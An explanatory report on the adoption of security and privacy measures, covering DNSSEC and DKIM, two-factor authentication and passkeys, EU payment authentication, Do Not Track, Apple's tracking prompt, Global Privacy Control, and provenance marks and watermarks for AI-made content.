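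Spam gives both email providers and senders a reason to use DKIM. Providers want to know which domain sent a message, and companies want their mail to reach the inbox. A provider can also treat a missing signature as one warning sign among many, so it avoids Bob's dilemma over unsigned messages. As more senders signed, providers could be stricter about unsigned mail. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require DKIM from bulk senders, and a company that emails millions of customers needs Gmail to accept its messages. Google has never made a DNSSEC signature a condition for reaching its users.

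### Is DNSSEC still worth deploying?

Huston argues that HTTPS has removed most of the need for DNSSEC. A server at a false address can't present a valid certificate for the right name, so the browser warns the visitor. With HTTPS, the website and its visitor bear most of the burden and get the benefit. DNSSEC requires work from registries, name server operators and resolvers, yet the browser usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signature and has to check the certificate anyway. Huston concludes that the industry could drop DNSSEC in its current form, though he is uneasy about giving up on secure names.

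Readers who replied to his essay pointed out that certificates depend on the DNS. Certificate authorities often confirm that an applicant controls a domain by looking up a code in its DNS records. An attacker who can forge the DNS response could get a genuine certificate and then impersonate the site over HTTPS. Signing the domain with DNSSEC prevents this forgery if the authority checks the signature.

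DNSSEC can also protect mail between servers through an extension called DANE, which lets a domain publish its mail server's encryption key in signed records. A sending server that checks these records can refuse to send the message unencrypted, which blocks the kind of tampering Clark and colleagues described. DANE could have done something similar for websites, but browser makers disliked the extra time needed to check signatures (APNIC's *DNS-OARC 30* (2019)). By then the existing certificate system was also too entrenched to replace easily.

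Specialists still disagree about DNSSEC. In the mailing-list discussion *Against against DNS*, Callas (2025) defended a 2015 essay that opposed DNSSEC and said that Huston's piece supported the essay. A reply in the same discussion argued that the old objections had weakened, since the root had no signature until 2010 and DANE arrived later still. Against such points, Huston argues that too few domains are signed for anyone to build a widely used service on DNSSEC.

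Huston is probably right that DNSSEC adds little for someone opening a web page. The replies are stronger on certificates and email, where DNSSEC can help without universal adoption. A domain owner can benefit from signing as soon as certificate authorities and other mail servers check the signatures, whatever resolver its visitors use.

HTTPS is a much poorer substitute for RPKI than for DNSSEC. It can stop an impostor from reading misdirected traffic, but it can't send that traffic to the right place, so users still can't reach the website. Network operators therefore had a strong reason of their own to adopt RPKI even after HTTPS had spread.

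## Stronger logins: two-factor authentication and passkeys

Someone who secures their own account is safer immediately, even if nobody else does the same. In the threshold model, almost all of the benefit is private, so people have no reason to wait for others, unlike with encrypted messaging. Yet few people turned on two-factor authentication while it was optional. Many began using it when companies enrolled them automatically or the law required it. Passkeys, a newer way to log in, may depend less on such measures because they also save time.

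### Passwords, codes and passkeys

When Alice sets a password, the site normally stores a scrambled version. At each login it scrambles what she types and compares the result with the stored version. Anyone else who learns the password can log in as Alice, whether they guess it, trick her into typing it on a fake page, or find it in data stolen from another site where she used the same one.

Two-factor authentication requires two different kinds of evidence of identity. WeLiveSecurity (2021) lists the three usual kinds as something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a phone), and something you are (such as a fingerprint). The second factor is often a one-time code. The site can text a random number to the user's phone, and the user types it in after the password. If the user has an authenticator app instead, the site and the app share a secret at set-up, and each combines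 it with the current time to compute the same short-lived code.

A thief who has only the password can no longer get in. But a fake site can ask Alice for both her password and her code, then enter them on the real site before the code expires. Thieves can also get her texted codes by persuading her phone company to move her number to their SIM card.

A passkey avoids these problems because Alice never types a secret. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining passkey*, describes how it works:

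1. Alice's device creates a pair of keys for one website. The private key stays on the device or in a password manager that syncs it, and the site stores the public key.
2. When she logs in, the site sends a random challenge.
3. She unlocks the private key with her fingerprint, face or screen-lock PIN, and the device signs the challenge.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

The device uses the passkey only on the site it belongs to, so a fake bank site at a misspelled address can't use it to log in as Alice, even if she is fooled. Hackers who break into the real site find only public keys, which don't let them log in.

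| Attack | Password only | Password and texted code | Passkey only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a password leaked from another site | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Running a fake page that relays whatever the user types | Works | Works | Fails |
| Stealing the password and taking over the phone number | Works | Works | Fails |
| Persuading the user to send money | Works | Works | Works |

The last column applies only if the site has stopped accepting passwords. Few sites have, so an attacker can often ignore the passkey and target the password.

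### When the second factor was optional

In the second half of 2020, only 2.3% of active Twitter accounts had any second factor turned on, according to SecurityWeek's *Why Are Users Ignoring Multi-Factor Authentication*. By then security experts had been recommending two-factor authentication for a decade. TechPlugged's *Twitter to charge for text-based two-factor authentication* gives 2.6% for 2021. About three quarters of those users relied on texted codes, the weakest common method, and Twitter later decided to charge for the codes.

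Some of the other 97% were probably throwaway accounts, so adoption may have been higher among accounts worth protecting. But even on those accounts, most users had no money at stake, unlike the participants in Redmiles and colleagues' experiment. A hijacker who posts a scam from someone's account mainly harms the followers who trust it.

### Google turns it on for 150 million people

In October 2021 Google planned to enrol 150 million accounts in two-step verification, its version of two-factor authentication, by the end of the year. Fortune (2021) reported that YouTube creators would also have to turn it on by November 1 to access their channels. The following February, Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had automatically enrolled over 150 million people and required the second step for over 2 million YouTube creators. They were a small minority of the billions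 of people who used Google's products, but enrolling them had taken only a few months.

Kim, a director at Google, also reported "a 50% decrease in accounts being compromised among those users". 9to5Google quotes Google as comparing them with "those not enrolled", and SC Media understood the figure the same way, though Kim's wording sounds like a comparison of the same accounts before and after enrolment. ZDNet's *Google has auto enrolled 150 million users in 2-step verification* quotes a narrower version that counts only accounts hijacked through password theft.

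If Google did compare enrolled accounts with the rest, the figure probably exaggerates the effect. Ausdroid says that Google enrolled only users whose accounts were "ready", and HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts* (2022) also says that the accounts had to be suitably configured. Kim advises people to prepare an account by adding a phone number and a backup email address. People who had already done this were probably more careful than average and would have had fewer accounts hijacked anyway.

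A before-and-after comparison would avoid this problem, but it would also reflect any change in attackers' behaviour or in Google's other defences. Google could have measured the effect properly by enrolling a random half of the ready accounts first and comparing the two halves.

Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* points out that Google didn't say how many accounts had been compromised, so the absolute benefit is also unknown. Halving the number of hijackings would spare 75,000 people a year if one in 1,000 of these accounts had been hijacked annually, but only 750 if the rate had been one in 100,000. Some benefit is very likely, since a second step stops anyone who has only the password. But the announcement is much better evidence that a default can spread a protection than of how much harm this one prevents.

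### Europe's payment rules

Some organisations must use a second factor. Kim mentions a US executive order that requires government agencies to use one, and some insurers require the same of the companies they cover. The European Union imposed a broader requirement that affects most people who pay electronically.

Since 2020, EU law has required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, which means checking two factors. For remote payments, the approval must also be specific to the amount and the recipient. If Alice approves €80 to a bookshop, a thief who intercepts her approval can't use it to send €800 somewhere else.

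The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It finds that banks and other payment firms applied the check to about 77% of credit transfers by value in 2024. For card payments, PwC Legal puts the share at 64% by value but only 40% by number.

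Most of the card payments without a check were exempt. Low-value contactless payments made up 79% of them, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. This exemption probably leads to little fraud, because fraud made up only 0.007% of the value of in-person card payments, compared with 0.091% for remote ones. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) lists other common reasons for skipping the check, including trusted recipients, payments that the merchant initiates, and payments that an analysis rates as low-risk. Some of these exemptions are riskier. EBA (2025) warns that new kinds of fraud often target exempt payments.

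The regulators conclude that the rule has reduced fraud. Their main evidence is that the fraud rate for EEA cards was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the check may not be required, than for domestic payments. But international payments may be riskier for other reasons. Most card fraud crossed a border, while only 30% of it by value involved recipients outside the EEA, so much of it took place between countries that both have the rule. Among credit transfers, there was more fraud on payments with the check than on those without it, probably because banks check the riskier ones. Complete figures start only in 2022, so the regulators can't compare fraud before and after the rule began. The rule very likely reduced card fraud, but by much less than a factor of 17.

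Fraudsters also get around the check by persuading customers to make the payment themselves. Such payments accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total payment fraud rose by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, though it stayed at about 0.002% of all payments by value.

Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, compared with 38% for card fraud. Anderson's account of cash machine fraud suggests that banks would work harder to stop these scams if they had to refund the victims. Stricter authentication would do little to stop them, since the real customer approves the payment.

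### The cost of an extra step

Some honest buyers will give up when a bank interrupts a purchase with another check. The regulators' report covers completed payments, including fraudulent ones, so it can't show how many sales were lost. The closest evidence is a survey about logins by the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, in which 47% of consumers said they were likely to abandon a purchase or sign-in if they couldn't remember their password. Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people actually do so.

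Even a small loss of sales would matter to a shop. At the 2024 rate, fraud amounts to 91 cents of every €1,000 that people spend remotely by card. If a shop makes 10% profit on its sales and the extra step drives away 1% of its buyers, it loses €10 in revenue and €1 in profit for every €1,000 of sales, slightly more than the 91 cents of fraud. Fraud would presumably be higher without the rule, but the shop wouldn't bear all of it. A shop acting alone could therefore have good reason to avoid the check. A rule for the whole market changes this, because buyers who dislike the step can't easily go to a competitor that skips it.

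### Safer and faster

Passkeys could remove this conflict between security and convenience. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) draws on a survey of nine large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Signing in took 8.5 seconds on average with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with traditional two-factor methods. Passkey logins succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for other methods. Herley's objection to most security advice wouldn't apply to a protection that makes logging in quicker.

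These figures come from members of a group that promotes passkeys, and passkey users may have newer phones or be better with technology. The 31.2-second figure also doesn't measure logins where the browser fills in an ordinary password. But Amazon's experience suggests that convenience does attract people. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, says customers like passkeys mainly because they are much easier to use, according to Thurrott's *456 Million Amazon Customers Have Enrolled in Passkeys*.

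Passkeys also save companies money, because they send fewer texted codes and reset fewer passwords. A streaming service that cares little about account theft could still find passkeys worth offering.

The other big difference from earlier tools is that people already have the equipment passkeys need. Security keys, small devices that plug into a computer or phone, also protect against phishing, but people have to buy and carry them. In 2021 only 0.5% of Twitter's two-factor users had one. Apple, Google and Microsoft have built passkeys into their phone and computer software, so most people can create a passkey with the fingerprint reader or PIN they use every day.

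But these gatekeepers can't make every website accept passkeys. SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026) reports that a quarter of major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, still didn't accept them. The security researcher Scott Helme set up the website to embarrass the companies responsible. Cryptocurrency exchanges have been among the most eager adopters, and Help Net Security's *Passwordless adoption moves from hype to habit* links this to the value of what they protect.

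### Having a passkey and using it

*World Passkey Day* (2026), a newsletter with industry benchmarks, treats adoption as three numbers multiplied together: the share of people who could use a passkey, the share of those who create one, and how often they then use it. Published figures differ widely because they measure different stages:

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts that could use a passkey, nine large companies, 2025 | 93% |
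| Accounts with a passkey, same companies | 36% |
| Sign-ins with a passkey, same companies | 26% |
| People with a passkey on at least one account, ten countries, April 2026 | 75% |
| People who regularly use passkeys where available, same survey | 49% |
| Logins to Google by Dashlane users, 2025–2026 | 28% |
| Logins to Amazon by Dashlane users, 2025–2026 | 17% |

The first three rows are from the FIDO Alliance's index and the next two are from its survey. The last two are from *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) and cover only users of the password manager Dashlane. These users are probably more interested in security than most people, but they have less to gain from passkeys because Dashlane already fills in their passwords.

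At the nine companies, the main reason people didn't sign in with a passkey was that they didn't have one. Only about 39% of the accounts that could have had a passkey did. If accounts with a passkey signed in as often as those without, they used it for about 72% of their sign-ins. People who set up a passkey probably sign in more often than average, in which case the true share is below 72%.

Totals can mislead for the same reason. Amazon said in October 2026 that more than 500 million customers had enabled passkeys, but many of them may still log in with a password. The FIDO Alliance estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use worldwide, but one person can have dozens.

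Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people use them. In a survey of security professionals, 87% knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Employers often choose how their staff log in, and the FIDO Alliance found that 57% of organisations still relied mainly on login methods that are open to phishing.

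Defaults and requirements have had a larger effect. Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in 2023, and 9to5Mac cites Dashlane data showing that their use at Google then rose by more than 350%. Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, has required every user to create a passkey since May 2025, and passkey logins there rose by 269%. Few companies require passkeys for every user. Google Ads now requires one for sensitive actions, and the owner of Yahoo Japan has set a deadline of spring 2027 for its users. Even a protection that saves people time seems to need companies to make it the default or require it.

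### Losing a phone, or leaving Apple

People often worry about losing the phone that holds their passkeys. Password managers, including Apple's and Google's, can copy passkeys to a new device, but the owner first has to get back into the account that stores them. Websites also need a way to let in people who can't recover their passkeys. If a website does this by emailing a login link, an attacker who controls the email account can use the link too, however strong the passkey is.

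Dashlane recommends that services start removing passwords and one-time codes. This would remove the easiest way for attackers to get in, but it would also leave honest users with fewer ways to recover their accounts. Supporters of passkeys can cite the FIDO Alliance's index, in which companies reported up to 81% fewer help desk incidents related to signing in. That figure is the best result reported, though, and a count of incidents doesn't show how hard each one was to fix. People can also protect themselves by registering a second device or a security key, but that is little help to someone who owns only one phone. This is a good reason not to remove the alternatives too quickly.

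Critics also object that passkeys tie people more closely to Apple or Google. Someone with a hundred passkeys in Apple's password manager may hesitate to buy an Android phone. Apple has partly addressed this objection. In iOS 26 and Apple's other 2025 operating systems, users can move passkeys between Apple's password manager and other companies' managers, according to AllMind AI's *Apple @ Work*. Users can also store their passkeys in an independent company's password manager from the start.

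Moving passkeys to a new password manager is easier than leaving WhatsApp, because nobody else has to move too. But people have to do it while they can still open the old password manager. Someone who has lost access must recover each account separately, through whatever method each website offers.

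## Limits on tracking: Do Not Track, Apple's prompt and Global Privacy Control

Websites can save money by accepting passkeys, but many lose money if they stop tracking visitors, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know. Three systems have let people ask not to be tracked. Do Not Track was a browser setting that most websites ignored, as they were free to do. Apple's App Tracking Transparency makes iPhone apps ask permission to track, and withholds an advertising identifier from any app whose user says no. Global Privacy Control is a browser signal much like Do Not Track, but about a dozen US states require companies to obey such signals.

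### How tracking works

Suppose Alice looks at running shoes in an online shop and then reads a newspaper's website, and both pages carry adverts placed by the same company. That company can store a cookie, a small file containing an identification number, in her browser. Her browser sends the number back whenever it loads something from the company, so the company can tell that the same person visited both sites and show her adverts for shoes beside the news. This is called a third-party cookie because it belongs to neither the shop nor the newspaper.

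Apps can do the same with a number that the phone's operating system supplies. Apple calls its number the Identifier for Advertisers, or IDFA. Large companies such as Google, Meta and Apple depend less on these shared identifiers, because they can record what people do while logged in to their own services. A small publisher has little data of its own.

| System | If the user does nothing | Who loses income from a refusal | Who can enforce it |
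|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Most browsers send no request | Websites and advertising companies | Nobody, unless a company has promised to comply |
| Apple's prompt | Apps don't get the IDFA | App publishers and advertising companies | Apple, which controls the IDFA and the App Store |
| Global Privacy Control | Most browsers send no request | Businesses that sell or share personal data | State regulators, through fines |

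### Do Not Track and the quarrel over Microsoft's default

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009, Firefox added it in 2011, and the other major browsers followed. When a user turned it on, the browser only added a short line to every request, asking the site not to track the user. Direct Message News' *Global Privacy Control improved on Do Not Track* (2026) describes Do Not Track as a request that companies could ignore. American regulators could pursue a company that broke a promise to honour the signal, so the safest course was to make no promise. A 2013 California law made sites disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored it.

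In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade groups, pledged that its members would honour browsers' Do Not Track signal. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates were meanwhile writing a standard for it at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but they couldn't agree on what the signal should require. Advocates wanted companies to stop collecting people's browsing histories, while advertisers were willing to stop targeting adverts but wanted to keep collecting much of the data.

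Then Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn the signal on by default. The set-up screen told users about it and let them turn it off, but anyone who accepted the recommended settings would send the request. Microsoft argued that people should have privacy unless they decided to give it up. Advertisers replied that a signal sent by default didn't reflect a user's choice, and the draft standard did require the signal to reflect a deliberate decision. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a change to Apache, a widely used web server, that made it discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10, though the Apache project later removed the change. The advertising alliance told its members they needn't honour Microsoft's default, and Yahoo said it would ignore it.

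The advertisers had a fair point about the wording of the standard, but money probably mattered more. Suppose a site earns 20% less from each visitor it can't track. If 5% of visitors send the signal, honouring it costs the site 1% of its advertising income. If 80% send it, the cost is 16%. In the threshold model, each new adopter of most protections makes the next more willing to join, but each new user of this signal made websites less willing to honour it. A default that reached nearly everyone was therefore almost bound to end voluntary cooperation. The default also hurt Internet Explorer users who had deliberately chosen the setting, because websites couldn't tell them from the rest.

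The advertising alliance left the W3C group in 2013, and Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because an unusual setting makes a browser easier to recognise, which could help trackers. Firefox removed it in 2025.

### What Apple's prompt changed

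Microsoft could send a Do Not Track request on its users' behalf, but it had nothing to withhold from a website that ignored the request. Apple could withhold the IDFA, a number that advertisers use to identify a phone. Since April 2021, an app has had to ask the user before combining its data with other companies' data for advertising, and if the user refuses, the phone doesn't give the app the IDFA. Previously, apps got the IDFA unless the user found a setting that blocked it.

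Most people who saw Apple's prompt refused tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) cites early data in which between 60% and 95% refused. The advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that 11–15% agreed soon after the launch. It also reports an industry average from the measurement company Adjust, which reached 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year before. The early and late figures come from different samples, so the long-term rise may be smaller than it looks. Apps also choose whether and when to ask, and those that expect a refusal may not ask.

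In the later sample of *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023), advertisers could track 91% of Android users but only 17% of Apple users. Most of that gap of 74 percentage points must come from Apple's prompt and from the default that applies when a user hasn't agreed to tracking. iPhone owners may care somewhat more about privacy, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

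### Tracking that continued

Kollnig and colleagues tested whether refusing tracking stopped it. They compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before Apple's new rules and one updated since. They searched the code for known tracking libraries, then ran each app for 30 seconds on an iPhone and recorded what it sent. They told every app not to track on the phone with the newer versions.

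Of the older versions, 26% sent the IDFA over the internet, while none of the newer ones did. Many developers seem to have stopped using the identifier without asking users for permission, since about half of the updated apps contained the code needed to read it but only a quarter declared that they might request permission.

But the median app contained three tracking libraries both before and after the change. The share of apps that sent the phone's model rose from 60% to 75%. A company that combines enough such details can often identify an individual phone. This is called fingerprinting. The researchers found nine apps that got a shared identifier this way from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Apple forbids fingerprinting, and the researchers reported the apps in November 2021. Three months later, some of the apps were still fetching an identifier, and others had added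 encryption that hid what they were sending.

Apps may also send device details for ordinary reasons such as fixing bugs, and a 30-second test without any user input misses a lot. The study therefore gives strong evidence that Apple's block on the IDFA worked, but it can't show how much tracking survived by other means. Apple did worse where it relied on developers' own declarations. Developers of about 22% of the apps declared on their App Store privacy labels that the apps collected no data, but Kollnig and colleagues found at least one tracking library in 80% of those apps.

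### What refusals cost

Estimates of publishers' losses vary widely:

| What the study compared | Effect on publishers' advertising income |
|---|---|
| Adverts targeted with tracking cookies and adverts matched to the page, 2019 | 4% more with cookies |
| EU users with and without tracking, before the stricter privacy rules | 18.3% less without tracking |
| EU users with and without tracking, after those rules and Apple's prompt | 23.3% less without tracking |
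| Visitors to 500 large publishers, with cookies disabled for a random group, 2019 | 52% less without cookies |

The first figure comes from a study cited in *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022), and the next two come from *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*. Google ran the last test and clearly stood to benefit from a large number, but random assignment is a good way to make the two groups comparable.

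In all these comparisons, advertisers can move their budgets towards users who are still trackable and away from everyone else, which widens the gap between the two groups. If nobody were trackable, much of that money would presumably go to untargeted adverts. The larger figures therefore probably overstate what publishers would lose if tracking ended for everyone. They are more relevant to a publisher whose readers mostly refuse tracking while its competitors' readers don't.

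The large platforms lost money too. Kollnig and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* estimate that leading technology companies lost about $10 billion. They also cite a later report in the same newspaper that companies had found the effect smaller than they feared. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year. Neither estimate has a comparison group, and Meta had campaigned against the prompt.

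### Apple's own advertising

Apple sells adverts in its App Store but doesn't show the tracking prompt for them. It defines tracking as combining data from different companies, whereas these adverts use data from Apple's own services. Bundeskartellamt (2025), the German competition authority, objected in a preliminary assessment that this definition didn't cover Apple's own practice. Other companies' apps had to show up to four consent screens in a row, while Apple's showed at most two.

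The screens also differed in tone. Apple's prompt for other companies' apps showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while the prompt for its own apps asked about "personalised ads". Nick Heer, a blogger quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), observed that Apple put the refusal button at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but at the bottom of its own.

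Leith (2026), in *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, recorded what one iPhone in Ireland sent to Apple. The App Store sent searches, taps and adverts viewed, along with identifiers tied to the user and the device, and offered no way to opt out. Searches for a diabetes app or a Muslim prayer app brought up related adverts, even though the test user had turned off personalised adverts. Matching an advert to the current search doesn't require a profile of the person, so these adverts seem less serious than Leith suggests. Linking what people do in the store to their identifiers is harder to defend. The test used a single older phone, but nothing suggests that Apple treated it unusually.

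Apple could also benefit from the prompt less directly. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of advertising income, so it would gain if the prompt made advertising less profitable and developers charged users instead. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, described by PPC Land, tested for this shift using Google's app store as a comparison group. It found that the prompt raised an app's chance of charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. That figure doesn't cover subscriptions or purchases inside apps.

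Four European competition authorities have acted against the prompt's design. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Germany and Poland accepted binding promises from Apple in August and October 2026. France and Italy objected mainly that Apple's prompt didn't satisfy privacy law, so publishers had to ask for consent again on their own screen, which meant users had to agree twice but could refuse just once. The French authority adds that small publishers suffered most because they depend on data from other companies (Autorité de la concurrence, *Targeted advertising*).

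The French and German authorities accepted that Apple may protect its users more than the law requires. The French privacy regulator said that small changes would remove the double request and keep the protection. This weakens the claim that the case forced a choice between privacy and competition, at least regarding the number of screens.

The wording is more contentious. In Germany, Apple must remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", and make the two prompts more alike in wording and button order. Publishers may use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, up from a sentence or two, and may combine the prompt with their own consent screen. Reuter (2026) argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that these changes weaken a warning that had protected people well. The authority says it wants a free choice and isn't trying to raise consent rates.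 It could have made the prompts equal by requiring the stronger warning for Apple's adverts too. Removing that warning from other companies' prompts will probably lead more people to agree, though no data exist yet.

PPC Land says Apple has four months from receiving the August decision, so the new prompt should appear around mid-December 2026. An independent trustee will monitor it for seven years. The decision binds Apple only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) describes similar terms in the Polish decision, which Digital Policy Alert dates to October 19, including neutral notices and a liaison officer for publishers' complaints.

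Apple rejects the criticism. A year earlier it had warned that pressure from regulators could force it to withdraw the prompt in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). It now says the agreement lets it keep the prompt. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, still sees a substantial basis for damages claims against Apple.

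### Why Chrome kept third-party cookies

Google's interests matched its users' when it promoted HTTPS, but less so on tracking, because most of its revenue comes from advertising. By 2020 Safari blocked third-party cookies by default, and Firefox blocked those of known trackers. In January 2020 Google said Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years, but it postponed the date three times. In July 2024 it replaced the plan with a proposal to ask users whether to allow them, and in April 2025 it dropped that proposal too. Chrome users can still block third-party cookies, but they have to find the option in the settings themselves.

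Google may have kept the cookies partly to protect its income. But removing them could also have helped Google against its competitors, which don't have its data from Search and YouTube. Britain's competition authority began investigating this risk in 2021, and the following year Google promised not to remove the cookies until the authority's concerns had been resolved. When Google abandoned the plan, it cited disagreement among publishers, advertisers and regulators.

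So competition law made it harder for Google to remove the cookies, just as it later made Apple soften its prompt. In both cases the regulators had good reason to worry, since a company that sells adverts shouldn't be free to set stricter rules for its rivals than for itself. But as a result, tracking stayed on by default for Chrome users. Making Google block tracking by its own advertising business as well would have dealt with both problems, but no authority had the job of doing that.

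### Global Privacy Control

A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. Like Do Not Track, it adds a short line to the browser's requests. *Explaining opt-out signal* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a signal as an automatic refusal of the sale or sharing of personal information and its use for targeted advertising. Californians already had the right to make a business stop selling or sharing their data, but they had to ask each business separately. The important difference from Do Not Track is that state rules now require businesses to treat the signal as that request.

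California can therefore punish a company that ignores the signal. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle the state's claims, which included ignoring the signal, and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 in a case that also involved opt-out signals. These cases show that the state enforces the duty, but not how many companies comply. Visitors can rarely check, because a company can pass on their data from its own servers, where their browsers can't detect it. Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*, a guide for companies, warns that a tracker can load before consent software has processed the signal, even if the software reports the signal as enabled.

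The signal also covers less than its name suggests. It doesn't stop a company from recording what people do on its own site, so it costs Google or Meta less than it costs a firm that makes its money by trading data. It works in browsers, but much tracking happens in phone apps.

Lawmakers have had to address the question Microsoft faced earlier, whether a default counts as a choice. Colorado doesn't accept a signal that is on by default in a browser pre-installed on a device, but it does accept one from a product that people install because its maker advertises it as a privacy tool. Brave and DuckDuckGo, two browsers marketed for privacy, send the signal by default.

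### California's browser law

California's Opt Me Out Act, passed in 2025, requires browsers to offer a built-in setting for the signal from January 1, 2027. Neither Chrome nor Safari had one when the law passed. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) says the setting must be easy for a reasonable person to find and configure. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, browser makers must also explain how the signal works, but they aren't liable if a website ignores it. TrueVault notes that the governor had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier. That bill also covered phone operating systems, and he objected to placing the duty on their makers.

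The detailed rules for websites won't be settled by then. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, began formal rulemaking on December 4, 2026, and will take comments until January 20 (CalPrivacy, 2026). Its proposal would expressly name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to obey the signal before loading any technology used to sell or share data, which addresses the fault that Cookie Gate describes. The regulator's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) would also apply the signal to profiles that don't carry a person's name. The signal would override any permission a person had given a particular site to sell their data, though the site could point out the conflict.

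The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that the law will also help people in other states. A browser maker may find it simpler to give everyone the setting than to work out who lives in California. But in states without such a law, companies could ignore the requests the setting sends, as they did with Do Not Track.

The law requires browsers to offer a setting, but users have to turn it on. Judging by Firefox's HTTPS-only mode and Telegram's secret chats, most people won't, even if it is easy to find. Use could be much higher if browsers asked everyone at set-up, as Apple makes apps ask before tracking. But the law doesn't require that, and Google would be asking its users to make advertising less profitable.

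## Labels and watermarks for AI-made content

Like Do Not Track, a mark on AI-made content depends on companies that gain little from acting on it. An AI company can mark every picture its software makes, but most viewers will learn that a picture is AI-made only if the social network reads the mark and displays a label. In a September 2026 test, four large networks labelled about three in five AI-made uploads. Laws in the EU, California and China now require AI companies to add marks, but people who want to deceive can still look for tools that don't add them.

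### Signed records of a file's origin

Content Credentials are signed records of where a file came from and how people have edited it. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), publishes the standard, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. For a photograph, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data that changes if anyone alters the picture.
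2. It writes a record that contains the hash and statements about the photo, such as the time and the camera model, and signs it with a private key.
3. It attaches the record to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer, much as a website does with HTTPS.
4. If the photographer edits the picture, the editing program adds a signed record of the changes.
5. The viewer's software checks the signatures and recomputes the hash.

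An image generator can do the same, except that its record states that AI made the picture.

If someone alters the picture and leaves the old record in place, the check fails. But anyone can remove the record, and people often do so by accident, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads discard it. Software can't treat a file without a record as suspicious, since most legitimate files lack one. Unsigned domain names and routes pose the same problem.

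A valid record doesn't make a picture truthful either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that credentials support checks on a file's origin "without establishing factual accuracy". For example, a photographer can stage a scene and shoot it with a camera that signs its photos.

### Marks inside the content

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, the best-known system, changes an image in ways that are too small to see but that a detector can recognise. These changes extend across the whole image, so the watermark can survive compression or cropping.

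A text watermark influences the model's choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from one half. Ordinary writing uses words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. The chance that at least 130 words of an ordinary 200-word passage come from that half is below 1 in 10,000, but the chance of the same proportion in a 20-word message, at least 13 words, is about 1 in 8. SynthID's method for text is more elaborate but also relies on a statistical bias, so it too works poorly on short passages. Thorough rewriting or translation can also remove the bias.

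| | Content Credentials | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Who signed the file, and its recorded edits | Usually only that a particular company's AI made it |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| After heavy editing | The check fails unless the editing program signs the change | May become undetectable |
| Who can check it | Anyone with free software | Anyone the company gives access to its detector |

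Limited access to detectors is a serious drawback. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found only six and fooled five of them. A shared watermark would at least reduce the number of detectors people need. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) says that Google is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on watermarking tools that use SynthID.

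### Where marks get lost

A mark helps a viewer only if the generator or camera adds it, editing software keeps it, the platform reads it and shows a label, and the viewer notices the label. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, viewers would notice a label on only 41% of files.

Popular generators now mark their output fairly reliably. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen carried a machine-readable mark. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

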